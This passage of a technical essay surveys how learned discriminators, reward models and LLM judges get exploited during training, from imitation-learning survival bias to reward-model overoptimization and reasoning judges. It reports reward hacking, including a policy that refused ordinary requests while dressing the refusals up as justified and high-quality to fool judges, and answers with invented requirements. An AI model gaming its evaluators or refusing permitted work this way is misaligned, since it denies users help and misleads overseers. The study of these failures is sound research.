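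Discounting reduces survival bias but doesn't remove it. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the first formula gives 27 for finishing and 11 for loitering. But a robot would still earn more by loitering than by finishing if it kept D above about 0.24, which it could do by staying close to the expert's path.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, work out the most tempting version of this. Suppose the discriminator gives a reward of R for every expert action and 0 for any other. One step from the goal, the policy can finish and collect R. Or it can alternate between a wrong action and a right one for ever, which earns

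γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR/(1 − γ²).

The loop earns more than finishing whenever γ is above 0.618. At γ = 0.99, it earns about 50 times as much.

Retraining the discriminator doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to exploit it. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two positions and a goal, in which the expert moves from the first position to the second and then to the goal. If the policy goes back to the first position once before finishing, an ideal discriminator trained on this policy gives D = 1/2 to the step from the first position to the second, D = 2/3 to the step to the goal, and D = 0 to the step back. At γ = 0.99, the detour earns a discounted reward of 2.44, compared with 1.78 for the direct route.

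Those scores are all correct, but training may still not settle on the expert's direct route. The discriminator compares how large a share of each data set a step makes up, while the policy's total reward depends on how many steps it takes.

### How much of the learning is imitation?

Survival bias can also make a discriminator look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls into a bad pose. They used an untrained discriminator that gave D = 0.5 to everything, so the robot received the same positive reward at every step and no information from the demonstrations. The robot still reached a true reward of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's, and did better than a policy trained to copy the demonstrations directly. A constant positive reward favors longer episodes, which the robot gets by staying upright,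 and staying upright is a large part of the task.

The same formula failed on two tasks that a robot arm had to complete as quickly as possible: reaching a block, and pushing one block next to another. The policy completely failed to imitate the human demonstrations, even with 600 of them.

Orsini and colleagues found the same pattern in their much larger study. In five of their ten tasks, longer episodes went with better behaviour, because an episode ended early if the robot fell or dropped a pen. On these tasks, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas, but its advantage disappeared when the researchers corrected for episode length. They concluded that much of the learning had come from the bias. Ho and Ermon's original results used the same formula, and their humanoid task also ends when the body falls, so the sign of the reward may explain some of their success. It is unlikely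 to explain all of it, since their imitator matched the expert, while the constant reward on Hopper got only a third of the way to expert performance.

Termination bias can produce equally misleading successes. *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning* (Dsouza, 2022), a personal research post, describes a discriminator trained only on the policy's own images, without demonstrations. It gave every image the same negative reward. Policies trained on this reward still learned to solve several mazes where the standard imitator failed, because reaching the exit was the only way to stop the penalties early. The method failed in a maze where touching lava also ended the episode. Dsouza could not get policies to learn from several fixed constant rewards, so this explanation may be incomplete.

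Kostrikov and colleagues correct both biases by learning a separate reward for the end of an episode. Finished episodes enter an extra state, marked by an additional input, and stay there. The discriminator learns to score this state from the demonstrations and the policy's episodes, as it does other states, and the last step's reward includes all the reward the policy would collect by staying there. If the end state and the expert's actions both score D = 1/2, finishing earns 69 at γ = 0.99, while the endless loop in Jena and colleagues' example earns about 34. With this correction, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations.

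However, a single end state can't distinguish between different ways of ending an episode. Jena and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds. In one, the policy had to open the red door, but opening any of the four doors ended the episode. In another, reaching either the goal or lava ended it. On tasks like these, log D and the learned end state both led to inferior policies. But they used their own version of Kostrikov and colleagues' algorithm and averaged over only three runs. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) likewise warns that heavy penalties can lead an agent to end an episode without finishing the task.

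Jena and colleagues recommend the formula in the table's last column, which can be positive or negative. If expert actions earn R and all others earn −R, finishing earns more than looping or failing early. That argument depends on the discriminator recognizing expert actions reliably and the policy being able to perform them. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that early in training, almost everything the policy does gets a negative score. If the robot's best attempt takes 50 steps at D = 0.3, it earns −42, while failing after 5 steps at D = 0.1 earns −11. The robot may learn to fail quickly before it learns the task.

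These biases come from summing rewards over a varying number of steps. In Ye and colleagues' loop for language models, the discriminator scores each response once, so a longer answer doesn't collect more rewards. However, a text discriminator can still rely on length as a feature.

### Skills that barely differ

In unsupervised skill discovery, a robot practises without demonstrations or a task, in the hope of learning movements that will be useful later. The method known as DIAYN, from Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, picks a skill number z at random at the start of each episode and gives it to the policy. A discriminator then tries to guess the number from the robot's situation s. Unlike the discriminators so far, it doesn't compare the policy with demonstrations, and it benefits when the policy makes its job easier. The policy's reward at each step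 is

log q(z | s) − log p(z),

where q(z | s) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct skill and p(z) is the chance of having picked it.

With two equally likely skills, the agent earns log 2, about 0.69, when the discriminator identifies the skill correctly and with certainty. A robot that runs left for one skill and right for the other can earn this much at every step. So can a robot that stands still and bends its knee by 10 degrees for one skill and 20 degrees for the other, as long as the discriminator can read the angle. The reward depends only on whether the discriminator can tell the skills apart, so a larger difference earns nothing extra.

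Eysenbach and colleagues noted this problem, writing that "a slight difference in states makes two skills distinguishable". To guard against it, they added a bonus for acting as randomly as possible. Random movements blur small differences, so skills must differ more to stay recognizable. In their experiments, this produced varied behaviour. A simulated half-cheetah learned to run in both directions and do flips, and a four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk in curves, though never in a straight line.

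Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) got a different result with the ant in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*. Their version of DIAYN learned to hold various postures without going anywhere. Their skills varied continuously instead of coming from a fixed list, which may explain part of the difference. The discriminator can then translate joint angles into skill values, and posing is easier to learn than walking. Park and colleagues also note that some researchers had got the robot to walk by showing the discriminator only its position on the ground. This requires a person to decide in advance which differences matter.

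One method for learning skills makes the reward depend on distance. It learns a map φ from situations to points, in which two points can't be further apart than the situations they represent. The reward for a step from s to s′ is (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z, which is largest when the step moves far in the direction given by the skill z. Over an episode, the rewards add up to (φ(final) − φ(first)) · z, so a robot can't earn much by making tiny changes. The skills covered more ground than DIAYN's in five simulated environments and worked better on seven later tasks. The method still depends on how distance between situations is measured, and moving far by that measure isn't always useful.

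Later work supports the criticism. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) cites three earlier papers for the observation that methods like DIAYN often learn "static" skills. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested DIAYN in grid worlds and found that its skills covered little of the space and didn't help exploration. The paper suggests two causes. The reward favours situations that are easy to tell apart over new ones, which is the shortcut described here. The discriminator also seemed to have trouble distinguishing the colour images it received, which would make its signal useless. The experiment doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

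The bonus for random actions doesn't guarantee useful exploration either. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives an example with five states and two possible worlds. At the start, an agent can take an action that reveals which world it is in, or move to one of two labelled states. It can never leave the state it reaches. If it has two skills and uses each to reach a different label, the discriminator can always identify the skill. Its actions have no effect once it arrives, so it can also act completely at random. It therefore gets the highest possible score on both parts of DIAYN's objective in the long run, without finding out which world it is in.

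## What happens when the discriminator is frozen?

A policy trained against a frozen discriminator usually improves at first. The training reward and the true reward rise together because the discriminator is roughly right about the kind of output it learned from. Later, the training reward keeps rising while the true reward levels off and then falls, so a developer who watches only the training reward won't see the decline.

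Ye and colleagues directly compared a frozen discriminator with a co-trained one, using GPT-5-Chat as the teacher. They call the co-trained version Generative Adversarial Distillation. For the frozen version, they first trained the student to imitate the teacher's answers for one pass over the data. They then trained only the discriminator for two passes, to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. Finally, they froze the discriminator and trained the student to get higher scores from it. The co-trained version had its usual joint warm-up, then two passes of adversarial training.

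The student with the frozen discriminator began reward hacking after around 300 steps. Its answers grew to as many as 1,300 tokens (words or pieces of words), close to the limit of 1,536, while the teacher's answers to the main test questions averaged 329. The student co-trained with its discriminator showed no sign of hacking. The researchers call this version stable over thousands of steps, which slightly overstates the evidence because a third of the roughly 2,400 steps were warm-up.

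The researchers infer hacking from the length of the answers rather than from a gold reward. The length shows that the student abandoned the teacher's style, but not how much worse its answers became. The co-trained students also became wordier, averaging 372 to 439 tokens on the main test. That is far below 1,300, but 11% to 36% more than the same models wrote before training. These averages come from checkpoints chosen only among those with answers of acceptable length.

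The frozen discriminator may have scored very long answers too high by chance, because it had seen few of them from either the student or the teacher. This is more likely than its having learned to use length to tell the two apart, since a 7-billion-parameter student that only imitated the teacher averaged 320 tokens, almost the same as the teacher.

### Why a fixed error becomes a fixed target

A rare error can come to dominate a language model's output. Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer. Ordinary answers make up 90% of its output, and their true reward and discriminator score are both 0. Good answers make up just under 10%, with a true reward of 1 and a score of 2. One answer in 10,000 is misleading, with a true reward of −1 but a score of 3.

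Suppose that each round of training multiplies the probability of each kind of answer by e raised to its score, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The discriminator stays frozen:

| Rounds | Good answers | Misleading answers | Training reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.01% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 45% | 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 96% | 2% | 1.98 | 0.94 |
| 6 | 71% | 29% | 2.29 | 0.42 |
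| 8 | 25% | 75% | 2.75 | −0.50 |
| 10 | 4% | 96% | 2.96 | −0.91 |

The discriminator is equally wrong about misleading answers in every row. This error has little effect in the first three rounds, because the policy gains far more by replacing ordinary answers with good ones. Once the ordinary answers are nearly gone, the policy can raise its score only by replacing good answers with misleading ones. Each round multiplies the ratio of misleading to good answers by e, about 2.7, however common the misleading ones are. A co-trained discriminator would learn to score misleading answers lower as they became common.

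Testing the discriminator before training would probably not reveal the problem. A sample of 1,000 answers from the original model has a 90% chance of containing no misleading answers, so the discriminator could score nearly perfectly on the test and still have the error that ruins the policy.

### Games and robots

The problem is older than modern language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method in which a person repeatedly picks the better of two clips of an agent, each one to two seconds long. These choices train a reward model, which keeps learning from the agent's latest behaviour because new comparisons arrive throughout training.

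To test whether this mattered, the researchers tried collecting comparisons only at the beginning. They replaced the person with a program that compared clips by the task's real score, so human error played no part. The agents did poorly. In the video game Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

Christiano and colleagues blame the changing mix of situations the agent encounters, which leaves the reward model with only part of the true reward. In Pong, for example, a beginner loses most points, so early clips probably show many lost points and few won. A reward model trained on them could learn that missing the ball is bad without learning that getting it past the opponent is good. Such a model can't help an agent improve once it never misses. The researchers concluded that human feedback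 generally needs to continue during training.

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, found a similar weakness in robots that learn from examples of success. These examples show only the desired end result, such as a block in the right place, not how to get there. The obvious approach is to train a classifier to tell the successes from situations that a randomly moving robot gets into, freeze it, and use its output as the reward. They compared this with their own method, VICE, which uses a co-trained classifier, and also trained robots on the true reward, which is 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere.

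They measured the final distance from the goal, averaged over five runs, so lower is better:

| Task | Frozen classifier | VICE | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through a maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged "ant" crawling to a point | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Arm pushing an object to a point | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

With the frozen classifier, the ant made almost no progress toward its goal, which was 3 metres from where it started. In another version of the experiment, where the ant had to satisfy the classifier only once per episode, it ended up 3.93 metres from the goal on average, farther away than when it started.

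A random policy rarely comes close to succeeding, so its failures are easy to recognize, and the classifier never has to learn to tell a success from a near miss. The hovering robot in the earlier example exploited this weakness. Fu and colleagues warn that an agent can exploit a classifier, but these distances don't show whether the ant did. It may instead have received a reward too uninformative to learn from. VICE also uses a differently constructed discriminator, so freezing was not the only difference between the two methods.

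VICE outperformed training with the true reward on the two harder tasks. The true reward is 0 until the robot reaches the goal region, so a robot that never gets there has nothing to learn from. A learned classifier can reward partial progress, which makes it tempting to use a learned reward even when someone could write down the correct one.

### How far can a policy go before the true reward falls?

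*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the score on the true objective rises and then falls as a policy is optimized against a reward model that predicts human preferences. The paper uses "overoptimization" to mean training so hard against any fixed learned model, including a discriminator, that the true objective suffers.

Asking people to grade every stage of every run would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. Its score was the gold reward. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons. They then froze each small model and trained a language model to raise its score.

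The researchers raised the score either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, where the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Best-of-n doesn't change the language model's weights, but it still favors answers that the reward model overrates.

The researchers measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point using the KL divergence, which is the average of log(new probability / original probability) over the new policy's answers. The KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so they used its square root, d. In the invented example above, d is 1.5 after three rounds, when the true reward peaks, and 3.0 after ten. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

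The gold reward gained over the starting policy followed two curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the initial benefit, and β describes how strongly the errors reduce it. Both depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold reward peaks at d = 2.7 with a gain of 1.36, and the gain is gone by d = 7.4. If β is 0.4, the peak moves to d = 4.5 and the gain rises to 1.79. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance.

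The researchers found these formulas by trying various forms and keeping the ones that fit, not by deriving them from theory. The reinforcement learning formula is probably wrong very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. But the best-of-n formula, which they had settled on using values of n up to 1,000, then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

Larger reward models gave higher gold rewards. In the reinforcement learning runs, α could stay the same for every size of reward model, and only β changed, with an approximately logarithmic trend in the number of parameters. A larger reward model therefore allows more optimization of the policy before the gold reward peaks, but each further gain requires multiplying the model's size.

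More data helped too. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that number, using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. A larger policy did not exploit the reward model any faster. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence. This surprised the researchers, although two sizes are limited evidence.

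The distance d is useful only for comparing runs of the same method. Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further than best-of-n does for the same improvement, and a policy can also change in ways unrelated to the reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the training reward instead of d, the two methods looked much more alike, with reinforcement learning reaching a somewhat higher peak. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early.

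Random scoring errors alone would not explain the fall. Suppose that the training reward equals the gold reward plus an independent error, and that both follow normal distributions. Among answers with a given score, the expected gold reward then rises with the score at a rate of

variance of gold reward / (variance of gold reward + variance of error).

If the two variances are equal, only half of any increase in the score is real, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. The gold reward can fall only if the highest-scoring answers are worse than those scoring slightly lower, as with the misleading answers in the table. Gao and colleagues therefore infer that their reward models' errors either did not fit the assumptions of this calculation or were not the only problem.

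### What later work has confirmed and revised

The same pattern appears in direct alignment algorithms, newer methods that train the policy directly on a fixed set of preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these policies get better and then worse as they move away from the starting point. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fit the results well, with win rate as judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. However, a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, fit about as well. So the rise and fall seems well supported, but the exact shape of the curve is less certain.

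Gao and colleagues had found no equally neat rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If K is the KL divergence that the policy may use up and M is the number of comparisons that trained the reward model, the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly like

√min(log M, K).

Their argument treats each possible answer as having an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. It has two parts:

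1. The original policy picks answers without knowing their rewards. Shifting its choices towards better answers costs KL divergence, and with a budget of K the average reward can't rise by more than σ√(2K). This accounts for the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves, where the gain is roughly proportional to d.
2. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data contain no information about any others. If a fraction p of all answers are suitable for a given prompt, the policy can at best choose among about 2pM answers that it knows something about. The best of them beats the average by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

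The smaller of the two limits applies. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), moving the policy further brings no more benefit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Because of the logarithm, adding data raises the limit slowly. With σ = 1, a thousand comparisons relevant to the prompt (pM = 1,000) limit the gain to 3.9, and a million limit it to 5.4.

To test this, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They recorded the highest gold reward each reward model achieved when choosing among up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. Log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better than √log M when the comparisons contained random errors. For the two larger reward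 models, √log M was significantly better than log M when the comparisons were error-free. The evidence is therefore stronger for sharply diminishing returns than for the square root.

The rule is a limited guide to training. The theory assumes that a comparison gives information only about the two answers compared, but real reward models generalize to similar answers. The theory also bounds how much a policy can gain, but doesn't predict how far the gold reward will fall afterwards. And Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool, so they haven't yet tested the rule on policies trained by reinforcement learning.

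### Does a stronger judge help?

If errors in the reward model are the problem, a more capable model should make fewer of them. Gao and colleagues' results support this for frozen reward models, but Ye and colleagues found no benefit for co-trained discriminators. Roughly doubling the discriminator's size slightly lowered the student's score, from 48.9 to 47.8 for a 3-billion-parameter student and from 50.8 to 50.5 for a 7-billion-parameter one. They think the student and discriminator need to be evenly matched.

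*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that score an answer immediately with reasoning judges, which first write out an analysis of it. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger model provided the gold reward, in this case gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model that scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its scores, and trained the reasoning judges to imitate its written reasoning as well. Each judge then stayed frozen while three language models trained against it for up to 1,200 steps.

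All the non-reasoning judges led to severe reward hacking. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained against, while their gold reward dropped. With larger judges, gold reward peaked higher and dropped later, which agrees with what Gao and colleagues found four years earlier with older models. But even the 14-billion-parameter judge only delayed the hacking, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it either.

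The reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to solve this problem. Policies trained against them also reached almost the maximum training reward, but their gold reward kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

The researchers found out why when they read more than 100 of the answers. A policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B had learned to refuse ordinary requests, and in every answer it surrounded the refusal with text that made it look justified and praised its quality. The gold judge gave these answers high marks, even though the researchers had already written its instructions to guard against tricks they had seen in earlier trials. They revised the instructions several more times to target this behaviour, but the judge still failed to detect it.

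Here the policy had found a weakness that both judges shared, so the training reward and the gold reward both rose, and comparing them would not have revealed the problem. The same could in principle happen in any experiment that uses a model as its gold standard. Although the falling gold reward in Gao and colleagues' runs was a clear warning, a rise would not have proved that the answers were improving.

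The policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B misled GPT-4.1 as well as gpt-oss-120b. GPT-4.1 is the judge on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with different prompts, where it compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and not far behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%, though both are far more capable models. It scored lower on the benchmark's hard prompts, at 39.1%. The policies trained from the other two language models did not score as high, so success with one judge doesn't always carry over to another. Both judges date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

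The researchers then changed the judges one feature at a time to find out what had made the difference. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers, where 100 would be perfect, next to the gold reward of the policies trained against it:

| Judge | Agreement | Gold reward late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | low |
| The same, with written marking criteria from the gold judge | 89.7 | low |
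| 4 billion, reasoning, without imitating the gold judge's reasoning | 85.1 | low |
| 4 billion, reasoning, after imitating it | 85.9 | high, from misleading answers |
| 8 billion, reasoning, after imitating it | 89.3 | high, from misleading answers |

A judge's agreement on a fixed set of answers poorly predicted what happened in training. The judge with the highest agreement in the table led to ordinary reward hacking, while one of those with the lowest agreement produced policies with a high gold reward. This fits the invented example, because a fixed set contains few answers like those a policy discovers after hundreds of steps of training against the judge.

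Judges did better when they had learned from the gold judge's reasoning and had learned to reason at length. Those trained on shorter reasoning gave worse results, and reward hacking was worse with judges that wrote only about 43 tokens before deciding than with those that wrote about 200. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning can be critical. A less encouraging explanation is that a judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning may copy its blind spots, so a policy that learns to fool one also learns to fool the other. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations, and both may be true.

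Comparing answers in pairs didn't help either. The researchers trained another reasoning judge to say which of two answers was better, and rewarded each of the policy's answers for beating its other answers to the same prompt. This took about six times as long as scoring answers one at a time. The policy again earned a high gold reward with misleading answers. Some included made-up requirements that the answer happened to meet, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own. The policy scored 90.8% on the benchmark's creative writing prompts and 86.2% on its hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%.

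## Does retraining the discriminator alongside the agent solve the problem?

Retraining fixes the main weakness of a frozen discriminator, though it brings its own problems. Once an exploit becomes common, the discriminator trains on it as a negative example, and it stops earning high rewards. This is probably why Ye and colleagues' co-trained student never drifted into 1,300-token answers.

Once the robot in the example hovers in every run, the latest negatives all show the arm over the box (a = 1) and the block elsewhere (b = 0). The demonstrations also show the arm over the box, so only b separates the two groups. Retraining moves all the weight to b, and the log-odds become −4 + 8b. The reward for hovering falls from 0.50 to 0.018, while a real attempt still earns 0.21 on average, almost twelve times what hovering now earns.

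The robot still has to discover that a real attempt earns more reward than hovering. It can't discover this if it hovers in every run, so its actions must remain somewhat random throughout the hovering phase.

### Forgetting an old exploit

Suppose the robot does go back to real attempts, and the discriminator trains only on the latest ones. A fifth of the negatives are now successes and the rest are failures with a = b = 0. There are no hovering images left. An ideal discriminator gives a success D = 1/(1 + 0.2) = 0.83, or log-odds of 1.6, because successes now turn up in both groups. If failures stay at −4, a training method that prefers small weights splits the difference between a and b again:

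log-odds = −4 + 2.8a + 2.8b.

Hovering earns 0.23 and a real attempt earns 0.18, so the reward again favors hovering. The discriminator then relearns that the block matters, the robot stops hovering, and the cycle can repeat without the robot getting better at the task.

A neural network wouldn't usually forget this quickly, because each update starts from the previous weights. But once the negatives no longer include hovering, nothing in the data keeps hovering's score low, so it can drift as the network adjusts to other examples.

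One remedy is to keep some old outputs among the negatives. If half of the negatives are old hovering images, the discriminator has to keep using b. Hovering still earns a reward of about 0.018, while a real attempt earns about 0.20.

Ma and colleagues tested such history buffers on language models in September 2026. They trace the technique back to image generation in 2017. They kept a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons, each containing a prompt, the teacher's response and an earlier response by the student. Half of every discriminator batch came from the pool and half from the current student. The old comparisons replaced new ones, so the discriminator did no extra training. The student learned only from its latest responses.

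In their example with two kinds of response, the teacher gives A 80% of the time and the student gives it 20% of the time, which makes the ideal score gap 2.77. Suppose the responses in the pool are half A and half B. The mixed negatives are then 35% A and 65% B, and the gap becomes

log[(0.8/0.35) / (0.2/0.65)] = log 7.43 ≈ 2.01.

A still scores higher, but a sudden change in the student's behaviour now has less effect on the reward.

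The averaging also makes the reward lag behind the student. Suppose the student already gives A 80% of the time, like the teacher, but the pool dates from when the student gave A 20% of the time. The mixed negatives are then half A and half B, so the reward gap between A and B is log 4, about 1.39, when it should be zero. The reward keeps pushing the student towards A until newer responses fill the pool.

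In the configuration that Ma and colleagues describe, the pool covers only 16 of the 748 training steps. That is enough to keep the discriminator from adjusting too much to one batch, but it doesn't protect against an exploit that the student stopped using 100 steps ago and then starts using again.

One of the two main arguments for the pool in their theory is that the discriminator's total loss is at least half its loss on the old comparisons, so it can't reach a low loss while ignoring them. In their example, a student switches from made-up answers to unhelpful refusals. Its latest outputs contain little information about made-up answers, although the student could easily return to them. The pool keeps the earlier examples in use.

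The second argument is about how far the learned reward is from the ideal one:

mean squared error = variance + bias².

Variance is how much the learned reward would differ between repeated training runs, and bias is how far off the average of those runs would be. Old comparisons add bias because they come from a different policy. Ma and colleagues assume that training on the latest outputs alone has no bias, that the pool reduces variance, and that this reduction exceeds the squared bias. Their conclusion that the pool reduces the error follows almost directly from these assumptions. If the pool lowers the variance from 1.0 to 0.7, it reduces the error when the squared bias is 0.2 but increases it when the squared bias is 0.4. The proof doesn't show which case applies to a real language model.

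The experiments are more informative. The researchers trained two students on GPT-5-Chat's answers, using three pairs of runs for each student. Three language models then graded the students on four sets of chat questions. The grader gave marks from 1 to 10 to the student's answer and to a reference answer, and the student's score is its percentage of the combined marks, so 50 means parity. The averages were:

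| Student | Grader | Before training | Plain imitation | Co-trained, latest outputs only | Co-trained with the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-27B | 41.5 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-27B | 42.4 | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0 | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B | 37.5 | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
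| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 39.8 | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

The pool raised the average score by 1.0 to 2.0 points. It helped in all 24 combinations of student, grader and question set, though these overlap too much to count as independent tests. For the Qwen student, the pool's gain was larger than the gain from adversarial training over plain imitation under two of the three graders. But a gain of one or two points from a model grader is modest evidence of better answers, since Liu and colleagues found that policies can learn to fool such graders.

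Ma and colleagues also measured the discriminator's accuracy just before each update, meaning how often it scored the teacher's answer above the student's latest one. Guessing would give 50%. In one run without the pool, accuracy fell below 50% six times in 748 updates, with a low of 41%. In the matching run with the pool, it fell below 50% once, to 46%. Average accuracy was similar, at 89.4% without the pool and 90.3% with it. When accuracy is below 50%, the discriminator is scoring the student's answers higher more often than the teacher's, as it would if the student had found a new exploit. But these dips can have other causes, and a single pair of runs is weak evidence.

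The pool did change what the discriminator rewarded. The two final discriminators' rankings of the same sets of responses agreed closely but not completely, with an average rank correlation of 0.80. The study didn't test forgetting directly, which would require saving answers that once fooled the discriminator and rescoring them with later versions.

### When the discriminator wins too easily

If the discriminator improves much faster than the policy, it scores everything the policy does close to zero, as in the example with the recoloured gripper, and no longer provides a useful reward. Co-training makes this more likely because every update makes the discriminator better at rejecting the policy's current behaviour.

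High discriminator accuracy doesn't always cause this problem. Ma and colleagues' discriminators picked out the teacher's answer about nine times in ten, and the students still improved. GRPO divides the scores by their spread, so it can use small differences between them as long as those differences reflect quality.

Xu and Denil treat this failure and exploitation as opposite errors. They try to avoid both with a correction that counts a fixed share η of the robot's images as good.

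Suppose half of the robot's images show successes, so η = 0.5. Suppose also that the discriminator gives D = 0.98 to every success, including the demonstrations, and D = 0.02 to every failure. The penalty on an image labelled as bad is −log(1 − D), which is 3.91 for a success and 0.02 for a failure. It averages 1.97 over all the robot's images. A standard discriminator can reduce this penalty by learning to tell the robot's successes from the demonstrator's. Xu and Denil subtract η times the same penalty on the demonstrations, which is 0.5 × 3.91 = 1.96. The remaining 0.01 comes from real failures.

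A flexible network could still lower its penalty by memorizing the demonstrations. If it gave them D = 0.999 and the robot's equally good images D = 0.5, the subtraction would give −3.1. A true penalty can't be negative, so a negative estimate is a sign of memorization. When the estimate drops below a small tolerance, the algorithm updates the discriminator to raise it again.

On the lifting task, with 50 demonstrations, the corrected method nearly matched expert performance and learned much faster than the standard method. On the stacking task, with 200 demonstrations, the standard discriminator began to overfit after about 10 million steps. The corrected method did far better but didn't reach the best possible performance. It also beat the standard method when the irrelevant objects on the table were cubes in the demonstrations and rectangular blocks in training.

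But the correction didn't eliminate overfitting. Performance on the arm tasks tended to level off and eventually decline. Xu and Denil suspect the cause is that many components learn from constantly changing data, and they consider the choice of η an open problem. A fixed η could plausibly contribute to the decline. In their lifting experiment, the share of the robot's images that the discriminator accepted rose to about η. If η is 0.5 and the robot succeeds 80% of the time, such a discriminator would have to reject many of the robot's successes.

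### Successes labelled as failures

Even with the false labels that Xu and Denil were correcting, an ideal discriminator would still score successes above failures. If every demonstration is a success and the robot succeeds in a fraction s of its runs, a success scores 1/(1 + s), which never falls below 0.5. A failure scores 0 as long as the robot still produces some, so the gap only narrows as the robot improves. A real discriminator can do worse by relying on irrelevant details. And when the robot always succeeds, the latest negatives contain no failures, so the discriminator can also start to forget that failures should score low.

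Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) ran into the problem in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, where an agent moved blocks around a small grid to follow instructions such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square. A discriminator, D, scored each picture of the grid together with the instruction, and the agent received a reward of 1 when the score was above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. This makes false labels harmful, because a success whose score drops from 0.51 to 0.49 receives no reward.

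One solution was to rank the agent's recent situations by discriminator score, discard the highest-scoring ones as possible successes, and use the rest as negative examples for the discriminator. Keeping the lowest-scoring 25% worked best, and the agent completed 99.5% of the instructions. When a larger share was kept, the agent learned faster at first, but its performance began to deteriorate after 100 to 200 million steps.

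The agent also learned faster than one trained on the true reward alone. Early in training, the discriminator had a false-positive rate of 20% to 50%, and Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that the resulting easy rewards helped the agent get started. An agent with the true reward learned well only with an additional training objective, with which it reached 99.9%.

This filter can also discard good exploits, because they get high scores too. Suppose the robot hovers in a tenth of its runs and fails outright in the rest. Discarding the highest-scoring quarter of its images would remove every image of hovering, so the discriminator would never learn to reject it. Bahdanau and colleagues warn that keeping too few negatives may leave out the most informative ones, and recommend tuning the share discarded for each task.

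When the filter works, though, the discriminator learns a reusable representation of the goal. After training, the researchers made the red squares immovable, and the agent's success on instructions about red squares fell from 98% to 52%. Training the agent further with rewards from the frozen discriminator raised its success to 69%. The standard loop ideally ends with a discriminator that gives all the policy's outputs the same score, which couldn't have helped the agent adapt.

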